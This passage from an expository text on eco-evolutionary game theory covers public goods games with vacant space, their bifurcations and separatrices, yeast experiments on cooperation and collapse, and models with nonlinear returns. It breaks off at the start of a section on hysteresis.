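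The required share of cooperators is lowest at a density of 0.483, where F changes sign. In a population that starts above this density, the share of defectors first rises, so the population needs a slightly larger share of cooperators at the start. The difference is small because groups stay large enough to favour defectors only briefly.

Larger groups change these numbers a good deal. *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (Roy, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same model with N = 30, d = 1.3, b = 1 and r = 4 before adding movement between populations. Cooperators alone need a starting density of only about 0.004 to survive, because a player is more likely to find at least one partner when its group has 29 other places. But the stable mixture has a density of just 0.12, and only 16 per cent of its members cooperate. The density is low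 because F is zero only when groups have about r members on average, and with 30 places per group, a much sparser population has groups of that size.

Both examples have only one mixed equilibrium. Hauert and colleagues show that F has exactly one root between 0 and 1 if r is between 2 and N, and at a given density only one share of cooperators can balance births and deaths. This depends on the pool growing in proportion to contributions. Otherwise, F also depends on the share of cooperators, and Gokhale and Hauert (2016) find in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* that a second mixed equilibrium can appear.

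### Six regimes as the return on cooperation rises

With N = 8, b = 1 and d = 1.2, Hauert and colleagues distinguish six ranges of r:

| Value of r | Mixed equilibrium | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.077 | None | Extinction |
| 2.077 to 2.166 | Unstable, without spiralling | Extinction |
| 2.166 to 2.366 | Unstable, nearby states spiral away | Extinction |
| 2.366 to 3.52 | Stable, nearby states spiral in | Mixture or extinction |
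| 3.52 to 6.53 | Stable, without spiralling | Mixture or extinction |
| Above 6.53 | None | Cooperators alone or extinction |

These outcomes assume that both strategies are present at the start. In the lowest range, cooperators can often survive without defectors. With r = 2, for example, a population of cooperators can maintain a density of 0.39. But a contribution of 1 never returns more than 1 to the contributor in any group, so once defectors arrive, their share grows until births can no longer match deaths and the whole population dies out.

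At the thresholds r = 2.077 and r = 6.53, the mixed equilibrium merges with a cooperator-only equilibrium. At the lower threshold, this is the low-density equilibrium, with a density of about 0.04, and a mixture with fewer cooperators then separates from it. At the upper threshold, it is the high-density equilibrium, with a density of about 0.82. Above r = 6.53, groups in a population of cooperators are small enough relative to r that defectors can no longer invade.

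As the return on cooperation, r, increases, the density of the mixture rises steadily, but the cooperators' share of it first falls and then rises. Their share is 100 per cent at r = 2.077, about 41 per cent at r = 2.5, 45 per cent at r = 4 and 76 per cent at r = 6.

The mixed equilibrium is unstable at first because it is too sparse. At any mixed equilibrium F is zero, so a small change in the mix alone does not cause selection for or against cooperators. The top left entry of the Jacobian is therefore zero, and the trace equals the bottom right entry, which records how a change in density affects the growth of density. The determinant is always positive, so the mixture is stable if the trace is negative. This condition reduces to

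d(1 − N z^(N−1)) + b(N − 1)z^N > 0.

With N = 8, b = 1 and d = 1.2, the left-hand side is positive when the density of the mixture is above about 0.146. Below this density, additional individuals raise growth per head by making partners easier to find, so disturbances in density grow. Above it, the loss of vacant space outweighs this benefit. The mixture becomes stable at r = 2.366, where its density reaches 0.146.

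The thresholds at 2.166 and 3.52 affect only how the population moves near the equilibrium. For example, *Pattern formation and chaos in spatial ecological public goods games* (Wakano and Hauert, 2011) reports eigenvalues of 0.008 ± 0.135i at r = 2.34, so disturbances oscillate with a period of about 47 time units and roughly double in size every two cycles. A population that starts near the equilibrium can therefore persist for a long time, with growing oscillations, before it dies out.

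The same six ranges may not appear for other parameters. With d = 1.3 and N = 30, Roy and colleagues find that the mixture becomes stable only at r = 2.99 but remains stable up to r = 28.6. In large groups, a defector does better than a cooperator over a much wider range of returns. If the death rate is high enough, the range in which the mixture changes stability disappears, and above the highest death rate that cooperators alone can survive, extinction is the only outcome.

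### Cycles as attractors and as boundaries

The change at r = 2.366 is a Hopf bifurcation, like the one in the density game with unequal growth rates. In that game a stable cycle appeared when the mixture lost its stability, whereas here the cycle is unstable and exists on the side of the bifurcation where the mixture is stable. The cycle is the boundary between the basins of the mixture and extinction. Populations that start inside it spiral in to the mixture, and those that start just outside it spiral outwards and eventually die out.

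Just above r = 2.366, the mixture's basin is a small closed region bounded by the cycle, so a separatrix need not be a curve that ends at a saddle. A population may die out because it starts with too many individuals as well as too few, since either start can lie outside the cycle. Wakano, Nowak and Hauert (2009), in *Spatial Dynamics of Ecological Public Goods*, use the same values of N, b and d and report that the basin grows with r but never includes every start. By r = 4 the boundary is the open curve described earlier, which runs from the low-density saddle to the edge where the habitat is full.

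Because the cycle shrinks to a point as r falls towards 2.366, a gradual decline in r can end in sudden extinction. The mixture still has a density of about 0.15 at that value, but just below it extinction is the only stable state. Increasing r once the population is very sparse does not save it, because extinction is stable for every r.

A stable cycle is possible with a lower baseline birth rate. In their correction, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli give an example with N = 8, b = 0 and d = 0.5. The mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable above r = 2.767. At r = 2.76 it is unstable, but a stable cycle surrounds it, so the two strategies can coexist in permanent oscillations. Extinction is also stable, and a population with too few individuals or too many defectors still dies out. As r falls further, the cycle quickly widens and then disappears, after which every mixed population dies out.

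In larger groups, a stable mixture and a stable cycle can exist under the same parameters. With N = 12 and r = 3.05, and the other values unchanged, the stable mixture is surrounded by an unstable inner cycle and a stable outer one. A population that starts inside the inner cycle settles at a constant mix, while one that starts between the two cycles approaches the outer one and keeps oscillating. A very large disturbance of the mixture can drive the population to extinction.

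For b = 0, Hauert and colleagues determine which type of cycle appears from the second-order and third-order terms that linear analysis leaves out. The Hopf bifurcation occurs at

r = N(N^(1/(N−1)) − 1),

which gives the values 2.767 for N = 8 and 3.041 for N = 12. The cycle that appears there is stable if N is at most 8 and unstable if N is at least 9. In the second case, a wider stable cycle can surround the unstable one, as it does in the example with N = 12.

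These cycles are a poor description of real populations when b = 0, because a cooperator among many defectors then has a negative payoff and so a negative birth rate, which has no biological meaning. To prevent this for every mix, b must be at least 1 − r/N. At exactly this value, stable cycles still occur in groups of up to six, but in larger groups the Hopf bifurcation produces only unstable cycles. Even where stable cycles exist, they occur only in a very narrow range of r. With b = 1, Hauert and colleagues found no stable cycles numerically for any group size. The unstable cycle matters more for the fate of such a population, because it limits the starting conditions from which the mixture can survive.

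### A lower death rate removes extinction

If d is 0.8 instead of 1.2, with N = 8 and b = 1 as before, extinction is unstable because both strategies grow at 0.2 per head in a nearly empty habitat, even without any payoff from the game. Defectors alone settle at a density of 0.2, and cooperators alone recover from any positive density.

There are now only three ranges of r. Below 2.546, defectors take over and settle at density 0.2. Between 2.546 and 7.098, the two strategies coexist. Above 7.098, cooperators take over. If both strategies are present at the start, each value of r leads to a single outcome, whatever the initial numbers.

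A few cooperators can spread in a population of defectors if F is negative at density 0.2. With z = 0.8, F is approximately 0.790 − 0.310r, which is negative when r is above the lower threshold of 2.546. The upper threshold is the value of r at which F is zero in a population of cooperators. Neither threshold depends on the population's history, because for a given r each single-strategy population now has only one positive equilibrium density.

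The mixture is also stable wherever it exists. The left-hand side of the stability condition is smallest at z = d/b, where it equals d[1 − (d/b)^(N−1)]. This minimum is positive whenever d is less than b, and it is 0.63 here, so the mixture is stable for any value of r and the resulting density. No Hopf bifurcation occurs, and Hauert and colleagues find that the population reaches the mixture from every starting point that includes both strategies.

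Density feedback therefore produces coexistence at either death rate, but bistability only when the population depends on the game to survive. With d = 1.2, baseline births cannot replace deaths, so a population that loses its cooperators or becomes too sparse cannot recover. With d = 0.8, baseline births keep a sparse or defecting population alive until cooperators spread.

### Why groups of two fail

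Coexistence requires groups that can be larger than r when the habitat is dense and smaller than r when it is sparse. Pairs cannot do this. If N = 2, the formula for F becomes

F(z) = (1 − r/2)(1 − z).

The factor 1 − z is positive in any living population, so the sign of F depends only on r. At lower density, players find a partner less often, but any group that forms still has exactly two players. Hauert (2006) points out in an earlier online tutorial, *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, that the feedback between density and selection therefore cannot operate in a pairwise prisoner's dilemma.

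In a pairwise game, defectors increase their share of the population at every density if r is less than 2, and cooperators do so if r is greater than 2. Vacant space therefore cannot make the two strategies coexist stably. If r is less than 2 and d is greater than b, any population that contains defectors dies out. If r is greater than 2, extinction and cooperation can both be stable, and the starting density then decides between them. With r = 4, b = 1 and d = 1.2, for example, cooperators settle at a density of 0.54 if they start above 0.12, and die out if they start below it.

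Coexistence is also impossible in larger groups when r is below 2. The smallest group in which anyone earns a payoff has two members, and even there a contribution of 1 returns only r/2 to the contributor, which is less than 1. Every term in the sum for F is therefore positive, at any density and for any N.

Three places are enough to let density change the direction of selection. With N = 3, F is zero at

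z = (3 − r)/(2r − 3),

which lies between 0 and 1 if r is between 2 and 3. At r = 2.5, for example, a payment of 1 brings back 1.25 in a group of two but only 0.83 in a group of three. Cooperators gain ground when density is below 0.75 and pairs are common enough, and defectors gain ground when it is above 0.75. Whether the two then coexist still depends on the birth and death rates, which determine whether any mix can maintain that density.

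## Yeast that share sugar: an experiment with a survival boundary

In the public goods game with vacant space, a mixed population may settle into stable proportions or die out, depending on its starting size and composition. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013) reports both outcomes in laboratory cultures of budding yeast. In *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary in the same journal issue, Allen and Nowak (2013) write that, to their knowledge, the study is the first experimental demonstration of density feedback in the evolution of cooperation.

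Yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose. If it has only sucrose (table sugar), it must first split it with an enzyme called invertase, which is encoded by the gene SUC2. The enzyme works just outside the cell membrane, so the cell that made it keeps about 1 per cent of the glucose and fructose, and the rest diffuses away and feeds other cells. Cells with SUC2 are the cooperators, and the defectors are a strain without the gene, which uses the free sugar and avoids the burden of making the enzyme.

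Density determines which strain grows faster. When cooperators are scarce, there is hardly any free sugar and both strains grow slowly, but cooperators grow faster than defectors because they keep 1 per cent of the sugar they make. When cooperators are plentiful, every cell has enough sugar, and defectors grow faster because they don't use resources to make the enzyme. Low density also favours cooperators in the public goods game, but for a different reason, which is that groups are small.

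### Sixty cultures in the plane of density and mix

Sanchez and Gore grew each culture in 200 microlitres of sucrose medium. After 23.5 hours, they moved one part in 667 to fresh medium and let the cells grow again. A culture therefore had to multiply 667-fold each day, a little over nine doublings, to maintain its population. The dilution acts like a death rate that the experimenter can set. The two strains carried fluorescent proteins of different colours, so an instrument that examines cells one by one could count each strain. Earlier experiments with this system had reset the density at the start of every growth cycle, which removed any effect of the mix of strains on density.

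Cultures of cooperators alone either collapsed or quickly approached a stable density, depending on their starting size. In four mixed cultures, which started with 1,000 to 10,000 cells per µl and 5 to 50 per cent cooperators, the density and the proportion of cooperators rose and fell without an obvious pattern. But when Sanchez and Gore plotted density against cooperator frequency, the four cultures followed orderly curves that turned in the same direction.

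The researchers then started 60 cultures from different densities and cooperator frequencies and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. A separatrix in the plane of density and frequency divided the cultures that died out from those that spiralled towards a mixture of 57,800 cells per µl with 8.6 per cent cooperators. A second set of 60 cultures, which started near the mixture and ran for eight days, also spiralled towards it. The spiral results from the same density feedback as in the public goods game, except that cooperators here raise density by supplying simple sugar.

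Defectors reduce the population's size very little. Cooperators alone settled at 59,600 cells per µl, only 3 per cent above the mixture, a difference smaller than the measurement error. Cooperators can supply the sugar even when they make up fewer than one cell in ten.

In the cultures that died out, the share of cooperators rose until the end. Selection favoured cooperation, but these cultures had too few cooperators in total to grow fast.

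### A growth model with two phases

Sanchez and Gore reproduce this behaviour with a simple model. Let x and y be the numbers of cooperators and defectors per µl, and n their total. Between dilutions they follow

dx/dt = gC x(1 − n/K) and dy/dt = gD y(1 − n/K),

where K is the density at which growth stops. The growth rates gC and gD each have one value when cooperators are scarce and a higher value when x exceeds a threshold. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, list parameter values for a model of this kind. K is 83,341 cells per µl and the threshold is 276 cooperators per µl. Below the threshold, cooperators grow at 0.31 per hour and defectors 7.5 per cent more slowly. Above it, cooperators grow at 0.47 per hour and defectors 6 per cent faster. Cells need about three hours to resume growth after a dilution, which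 leaves 20.5 hours of growth a day.

With these numbers, a population can die out while its share of cooperators rises. In a culture that stays below the threshold all day, cooperators multiply about 575-fold and defectors about 357-fold. Both increases are smaller than the 667-fold dilution, so each day cooperators fall to 86 per cent of their previous number and defectors to 54 per cent. After five days, a culture that started with 10 per cent cooperators has about 55 per cent, but it has lost more than nine tenths of its cells.

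In linear stability analysis of a population with daily dilutions, each eigenvalue is the factor by which a small disturbance is multiplied in a day. An equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. At extinction, the eigenvalues are the two strains' daily growth factors, 0.86 and 0.54, so extinction is stable.

In the model, a population of cooperators alone has two equilibria. Sanchez and Gore give the lower one as 440 cells per µl in the supplement to their preprint. A culture at this density starts the next day at 0.66 cells per µl and takes about 19.5 hours to reach the threshold of 276. It then grows fast for the remaining hour, which is just long enough to bring it back to 440. A deviation from this density grows by about half each day, but if a few defectors are added, their number falls by about a third each day. This equilibrium is therefore a saddle,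 and the separatrix ends there, as it does at the low-density saddle of the public goods game. At the upper equilibrium, density recovers almost completely within a day, but rare defectors increase by about 30 per cent a day, so this equilibrium is also a saddle.

At low density, the separatrix is close to the curve of 440 cooperators per µl, because defectors take up little of the capacity for growth. To survive, a culture needs about 44 per cent cooperators at 1,000 cells per µl and about 4.4 per cent at 10,000. At higher densities, the separatrix moves away from this curve because defectors use up nutrients that the cooperators need to recover. Sanchez and Gore located this part of the separatrix by simulating full cultures with many cooperator frequencies.

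### Resilience as distance to the boundary

The mixed population and the cooperator-only population have nearly the same density, but they lie at very different distances from the separatrix. Sanchez and Gore use this distance to predict resilience, which they measure as the largest dilution shock a population survives.

To test the prediction, the researchers diluted six cultures of cooperators and six mixed cultures 32,000-fold instead of 667-fold for one day. All the cooperator cultures recovered, and all the mixed cultures died out.

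This result is consistent with the threshold of 440 cells per µl. A 32,000-fold dilution has the same effect as thinning the culture 48-fold before the usual dilution. Thinning reduces a culture of cooperators alone from 59,600 to about 1,240 cells per µl, which is still above the threshold. In the mixture, it reduces the cooperators from about 5,000 to about 100 per µl, which is below it.

Sanchez and Gore repeated the test with shocks of ten different strengths and found that the mixture's resilience was about five times smaller. If the separatrix followed a constant number of cooperators, it would be about twelve times smaller, the ratio of 59,600 to 5,000. The population with fewer cooperators was therefore more fragile, but by less than the number of cooperators would suggest.

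Defectors can spread through a culture of cooperators and bring it much closer to extinction while leaving its density almost unchanged, so someone who monitored only total density would miss the loss of resilience.

### Sudden and gradual deterioration

A lasting change in conditions moves the survival boundary. In the model, a culture of cooperators alone needs 9,330 cells per µl to survive 1,739-fold daily dilution, about 21 times as many as at 667-fold dilution. To make up for the heavier dilution, the culture must reach the threshold of 276 after about 13 hours of growth instead of about 19.5.

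Sanchez and Gore brought six mixed cultures and six cultures of cooperators alone to equilibrium at a dilution of 667, then switched them all to 1,739 on the third day. All the cooperator cultures survived, but only one of the mixed cultures did. In a second experiment, they raised the dilution to 1,333 on day 2 and to 1,739 on day 12, and all the cultures of both kinds survived. The same happened when they raised the dilution gradually.

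Both experiments ended under the same conditions, which allow a stable mixture, but a population reaches that mixture only if it starts inside its basin of attraction. A sudden change to 1,739 leaves the old mixture, with about 5,000 cooperators per µl, outside this basin. At 1,333 the boundary has moved less, so cooperators alone need only about 3,500 cells per µl to survive, and the old mixture is still inside the basin for 1,333. The population can then move to the mixture for 1,333, which has a larger share of cooperators and lies inside the basin for 1,739.

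A gradual change therefore works if each step leaves the population inside the next step's basin and lasts long enough for the mix to adjust. A population of only cooperators doesn't need the intermediate step, because it starts far above the boundary at every dilution in the experiment.

### Limits of the model and the data

The model switches abruptly from slow to fast growth at a single density of cooperators. Real cells must respond more smoothly, but Sanchez and Gore obtained very similar results when they replaced the switch with a steep, continuous increase. The growth rates are a bigger source of uncertainty. The growth curve that supports the two-phase form was measured in plates with no film cover and only brief shaking, and Sanchez and Gore warn that its parameters do not apply directly to the main experiment.

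The location of the mixture shows how far the numbers can be off. At this equilibrium, cooperators must gain as much on defectors during slow growth as they lose during fast growth. Let s and f be the hours of slow and fast growth per day, with crowded hours counted only in proportion to the growth they allow. With the values that Chen and colleagues list, a constant mix and a constant density require

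0.0233 s = 0.0282 f and 0.31 s + 0.47 f = ln D,

where D is the daily dilution. Solving for f gives f = ln D/0.846. Cooperators number 276 per µl when fast growth begins, so at the end of the day their density is

276 e^(0.47 f) = 276 D^0.56.

For D = 667 this is about 10,200 cooperators per µl, twice the measured number. The model predicts the pattern of outcomes well, but its predicted densities need checking against each experiment.

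The tests of resilience and environmental change used six cultures per condition. If the speed of deterioration made no difference, a split as uneven as one culture surviving in one condition and all six in the other would occur by chance in 1 to 2 per cent of such experiments. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but six cultures are too few to estimate survival probabilities precisely.

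Measurements are noisiest in sparse cultures, where the boundary matters most. Chance also affects the cultures themselves, because they can shrink to very few cells. After the usual dilution, a culture with 440 cells per µl starts the day with about 130 cells in its well. After the 32,000-fold shock, a mixture has about 30 cooperators left. Cultures that start identically near the separatrix can therefore end differently, so the sharp line in the model corresponds to a band in which survival is uncertain.

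### Later experiments

Chen and colleagues studied the same two strains as they approached collapse. In one experiment, they grew 30 mixed cultures from different starting conditions for 14 days at a dilution of 1,333. From the paths the cultures followed, they estimated complex eigenvalues with an absolute value of 0.83 and an angle of 39 degrees. A disturbance therefore shrinks by about 17 per cent a day and completes a cycle in about nine days, which confirms that the mixture is stable and that cultures spiral towards it.

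They then estimated the eigenvalues at eight dilutions from 50 to 1,600. The absolute value rose towards 1 as conditions worsened, so the mixture recovered from disturbances more slowly. In the forest model of Menck and colleagues, by contrast, the basin shrinks but the speed of recovery doesn't change. In yeast, slower recovery can warn of collapse when conditions worsen gradually. It is less useful for predicting the effect of a sudden change, because a mixture at a dilution of 667 may recover well at that dilution and still lie outside the basin at 1,739.

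The number of cooperators increased as the dilution rose and was highest close to collapse, while the number of defectors fell, so a large number of cooperators was a misleading sign of the population's health. The formula above explains the increase: doubling the dilution raises the density of cooperators in the mixture by nearly half. Higher dilution leaves fewer defectors to compete with, so each cooperator has more room to grow.

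The dilution at which cultures collapse varies between experiments, so the boundary found in one is only a rough guide to the next. Chen and colleagues found that mixtures collapsed near a dilution of 2,000, and no culture survived at 2,200 or above. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (2023), a reanalysis of data from an earlier yeast experiment, places the critical dilution at 1,600. But all six of Sanchez and Gore's cooperator cultures survived at 1,739.

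An experiment with bacteria shows that collapse can sometimes restore cooperation. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017, *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*) engineered a cooperator strain of *E. coli* that releases a molecule that helps cells survive an antibiotic. A second strain, the defectors, benefits from the molecule without making it. In dense cultures, a larger share of defectors led to a deeper collapse under the antibiotic. The researchers then spread populations at these reduced densities over many wells, so that some wells received only cooperators. Those wells survived the antibiotic far better than wells with only defectors. When they pooled the wells, cooperators had typically become more common and the population had recovered.

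This result qualifies the conclusion from the yeast experiment, in which every culture had to survive by itself. If a population is divided into many small groups, its average density and mix no longer determine whether it survives, because a few groups may lie inside the survival basin even when the average lies outside it. In the bacterial experiment, Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues inferred much of the recovery from separate tests of wells with only cooperators and wells with only defectors, rather than following one population through repeated cycles. Mutants that could resist the antibiotic without the shared molecule also appeared, especially in larger populations and at lower doses.

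In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) accept that the two yeast strains coexist but object to describing them as cooperators and defectors. The replicator equation assumes that strategies differ only in their payoffs from the game. But yeast cells that make invertase also grow faster alone on sucrose, because they keep 1 per cent of the sugar. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that coexistence seemed puzzling only because researchers applied an equation that leaves out this advantage.

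They illustrate the point with a Lotka–Volterra model in which the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

dn1/dt = n1(r1 − 3n1 − 5n2) and dn2/dt = n2(r2 + n1 − 4n2).

If r1 = r2 = 1, defectors (type 2) take over and settle at n2 = 0.25. A few cooperators added to this population have a per-head growth rate of r1 − 1.25, so raising r1 above 1.25 lets them invade, and the two types coexist.

The objection holds for coexistence, but Tarnita and Traulsen's model cannot produce the survival boundary. In the bounded systems they analyse, extinction is stable only if both r1 and r2 are negative, and then it is the only outcome. Yeast can either persist or die out under the same conditions because growth speeds up when cooperators are numerous, an Allee effect that the model's constant coefficients leave out. Explaining the experiment requires both the private advantage, which lets the strains coexist,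 and the shared benefit, which makes survival depend on starting conditions.

### Steering a population across a boundary

Increasing the dilution in two steps is a simple way to steer a population, since it keeps the state inside each new basin. Wang, Zheng and Fu (2020), in *Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control*, propose a more ambitious method. An experimenter changes the feedback rules while the population evolves, so that a boundary that repels the population at one time attracts it at another.

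Their model is a public goods game in which contributions grow by a factor rC for cooperators and rD for defectors. Cooperators get the higher factor because they have better access to what they produce. In groups of four, with q the frequency of cooperators, the payoffs are

PC = rC(3q + 1)/4 − 1 and PD = 3rD q/4.

Wang and colleagues keep rD fixed and let rC change along with the mix:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(PC − PD),

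drC/dt = ε(rC − α)(β − rC)(PC − PD) h.

Here α and β are the lower and upper limits of rC, ε sets the speed of the feedback, and h is a control function of the two payoffs that the experimenter chooses. Both rates contain PC − PD, so nothing changes wherever the payoffs are equal. With rD = 1.5, this happens at every point of the curve

rC = 1.5 + 2.5/(3q + 1).

The model therefore has a whole curve of equilibria, which mathematicians call a manifold.

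The choice of h determines which parts of the curve are stable. Above the curve, cooperators earn more than defectors and their share rises. The curve slopes downwards, so the state returns to it only if h makes rC fall fast enough. Otherwise, the state moves further away. The experimenter can therefore use one control function to bring the population to the curve and another to move it away.

In one example, the population starts with 20 per cent cooperators and rC = 1.6, below the value of about 3.06 at which the payoffs would be equal. The first control function raises rC until the state reaches a stable part of the curve. An increase of at most 0.01 then puts rC above the curve, and a second function brings the population to 100 per cent cooperators with rC = 2.5. In another example, three functions in succession bring the population to 50 per cent cooperators with rC = 2, and the third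 stops acting when the cooperators reach that share.

The method fails if cooperators are too rare at the start. Defectors then take over before the state can reach the curve, and switching later doesn't help.

Wang and colleagues compare an unstable curve in their model with the separatrix in yeast, and note that both move upwards when conditions worsen for cooperators. The similarity is limited because every point on their curve is an equilibrium, whereas a yeast culture on the separatrix moves along it towards the saddle. Their model's second variable is also the return to cooperators instead of population density, so its population cannot die out.

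Wang and colleagues suggest a laboratory test that changes the amount of histidine, a nutrient the cooperator strain cannot make, to change how fast cooperators grow relative to defectors. They did not try this on yeast. Such a test would also have to keep enough cooperators alive during each stage, because a real culture can cross its survival boundary before the experimenter switches to the next control function.

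## Public goods with non-linear returns: several mixtures and hysteresis

Yeast cells grow much faster once cooperators pass a threshold density, so the value of one more cooperator depends on how many there are already. The public goods game with vacant space leaves this out, because every contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Under synergy, each further contribution is worth more than the last, as when a third hunter lets a group bring down prey that two could not. Under discounting, each is worth less, as when a second alarm call adds little because the first has already warned the colony.

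### The value of one more contribution

Gokhale and Hauert describe both cases with one parameter, ω. The first contribution in a group counts in full, the second counts ω times as much, the third ω² times as much, and so on. In a group of N players with m cooperators, the payoffs are

PD = (r/N)(1 + ω + ω² + … + ω^(m−1)) and PC = PD − 1.

Returns are linear if ω = 1, synergistic if ω is above 1 and discounted if it is below 1. Eight contributions are worth as much as 16.5 contributions in the linear game if ω = 1.2, but only 4.2 if ω = 0.8.

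Suppose first that all groups are full. A player with k cooperators among its partners gets back rω^k/N from its own contribution, which costs 1. On average over random groups, cooperators therefore out-earn defectors by

(r/N)[1 + q(ω − 1)]^(N−1) − 1,

where q is the frequency of cooperators. Under synergy this advantage rises with q, so the population can be bistable. With N = 8, r = 3 and ω = 1.2, cooperators take over if they start above 75 per cent and disappear if they start below it. Under discounting the advantage falls with q, so the two strategies can coexist. With r = 10 and ω = 0.8, for example, they settle at 16 per cent cooperators.

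In both cases there is at most one mixture. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) gives a general rule for groups of fixed size, based on what a player gains by switching to cooperation when none of its partners cooperate, when one does, when two do, and so on. The number of mixtures equals the number of sign changes in this sequence of gains, or is smaller by an even number. A gain that only rises or only falls as more partners cooperate changes sign at most once, so a second mixture requires a gain that does both, or groups whose size varies.

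### Two mixtures with vacant space

Group size varies in Gokhale and Hauert's full model, which uses the same random groups as the linear game. The baseline birth rate is zero, so defectors alone always die out. Births balance deaths when vacant space z times the average payoff equals the death rate d. If both strategies earn the same, their payoff works out as F(z)/(ω − 1), where F(z) is the payoff difference between defectors and cooperators in the linear game. The density of any mixture must therefore satisfy

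z F(z) = d(ω − 1).

The left-hand side is a curve that depends only on density, and the right-hand side is a horizontal line. For r between 2 and N, the curve is positive in dense populations, negative in sparse ones and zero at the density of the linear game's mixture. With linear returns the line is at zero, so there is one mixture. Synergy raises the line, which can then cross the positive part of the curve twice, and discounting lowers it, so it can cross the negative part twice. A crossing is a mixture only if the corresponding share of cooperators is between 0 and 100 per cent. This agrees with the numerical results of Gokhale and Hauert, who found that there are up to two mixtures under either synergy or discounting and that the second is always a saddle.

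With N = 8, d = 0.5, r = 3 and ω = 1.2, both crossings count, and the population has three attractors:

| State | Density | Share of cooperators | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | – | Stable |
| First mixture | 0.43 | 38% | Stable, nearby states spiral in |
| Second mixture | 0.81 | 74% | Saddle |
| Cooperators alone | 0.89 | 100% | Stable |

The separatrix between the first mixture and full cooperation runs through the saddle. Near the saddle, initial density has little effect on which of the two the population reaches, because the saddle's stable direction is almost parallel to the density axis. A dense population loses its defectors only if it starts with at least about three quarters cooperators. The linear game with the same r, N and d has only two attractors, a mixture and extinction.

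Synergy also lowers the return r that a population needs to avoid extinction. In Gokhale and Hauert's examples with N = 8 and d = 0.5, mixtures first appear at r = 2.65 under discounting and at r = 2.2 with linear returns, while under synergy one exists at r = 2. With linear returns, the mixture is stable from about r = 2.8. Under synergy, it is already stable at r = 2.35, where the saddle appears. The two mixtures merge and vanish near r = 3.1.

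The figures for non-linear returns are approximate because the paper's density equation uses the average payoff of the linear game, which is exact only when ω = 1. With the full payoffs, a stable mixture requires r above about 3.0 when ω = 0.8, 2.77 when ω = 1 and 2.6 when ω = 1.2. The required r therefore still falls as ω increases, as it does in the approximate figures.

A population can die out even when the average return is high enough to sustain it. Gokhale and Hauert let the return r swing between 1.5 and 7.5 in the linear game. With fast swings, the population behaves much as it would at the average return of 4.5, and cooperators and defectors coexist. With slow swings, r stays too low for so long that the population dies out from every starting condition.

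### S-shaped benefits within a neighbourhood

Many benefits first speed up and then level off. Cells may need a minimum amount of a growth factor before they respond, and beyond some amount they cannot respond any further. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, study such S-shaped benefits in a growing population of cells. Each cell shares the public good with the others in its neighbourhood, which contains N cells including itself. If q is the frequency of cooperators in the population, the expected share of cooperators in the neighbourhood is

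pC = [1 + (N − 1)q]/N for a cooperator and pD = (N − 1)q/N for a defector.

The cooperator's share is higher by 1/N because it counts itself. The growth rates in an empty habitat are

gC = α(1 + e^σ)/(1 + e^(σ − βpC)) − κ and gD = α(1 + e^σ)/(1 + e^(σ − βpD)).

Here α is the growth rate without any public good and κ is the cost of producing it. The parameter β sets how strongly growth responds to cooperators, and the response is steepest when their share of the neighbourhood is σ/β. With n as density relative to the carrying capacity and δ as the death rate, the numbers of cooperators and defectors follow

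dn1/dt = n1[gC(1 − n) − δ] and dn2/dt = n2[gD(1 − n) − δ],

which gives the frequency equation

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − n)(gC − gD).

In this version N is constant, so the starting share of cooperators alone determines which state the population reaches, as in the density game with equal growth rates. In all the examples α exceeds δ, so extinction is unstable.

If growth increases linearly with the share of cooperators, a cooperator's own contribution always adds αβ/N to its growth. Cooperators take over if αβ/N exceeds κ, and defectors take over if it is smaller. With α = 1, β = 5 and κ = 0.5, the switch occurs at a neighbourhood size of 10 cells, and no neighbourhood size gives a stable mixture or two stable outcomes.

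On an S-shaped curve, the same contribution adds little when cooperators are rare, most at intermediate shares and little again when they are common. The next table gives the growth that a cooperator gains from its own contribution when α = 1, σ = 2 and β = 5:

| Share of cooperators | N = 8 | N = 15 | N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
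| 60% | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Plotted against the share of cooperators, each column is a hump, and the cost κ = 0.5 is a horizontal line. Cooperators gain ground where the hump is above the line and lose ground where it is below. With N = 15, the hump rises through the line at 14 per cent cooperators and falls back through it at 65 per cent. The direction of change is then

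0% ← 14% → 65% ← 100%.

The mixture with 65 per cent cooperators is stable, and so is a population of defectors alone. The mixture with 14 per cent cooperators is the boundary between them. With N = 8, the hump starts above the line and crosses it only once, so every population that starts with both strategies ends with 87 per cent cooperators. With N = 25, the hump never reaches the line, and defectors take over.

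The hump crosses the line at most twice because the third equilibrium is at the edge, where cooperators are absent. Mutation moves it inside. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, add mutation to a game in which the factor that multiplies the pool rises steadily with the number of contributors. Take groups of eight, a cost of 1 and a factor that rises from 2 for a single contributor to 8 for a full group. If 1 per cent of updates are random switches of strategy, the mix is constant where the curve 0.99q(1 − q)(1.5q − 0.75) meets the line 0.01(2q − 1). They meet three times:

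0% → 1.4% ← 50% → 98.6% ← 100%.

The two outer equilibria are stable, and the middle one separates their basins. Stable and unstable equilibria always alternate, because an equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the line from above to below, and the curve must cross back up between two such crossings.

*Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025) analyses another way of combining synergy and discounting, in which a stable mixture can exist alongside stable full cooperation rather than alongside full defection.

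### A hysteresis loop

As the neighbourhood grows in the model of Kimmel and colleagues, the hump sinks and its two crossings approach each other:

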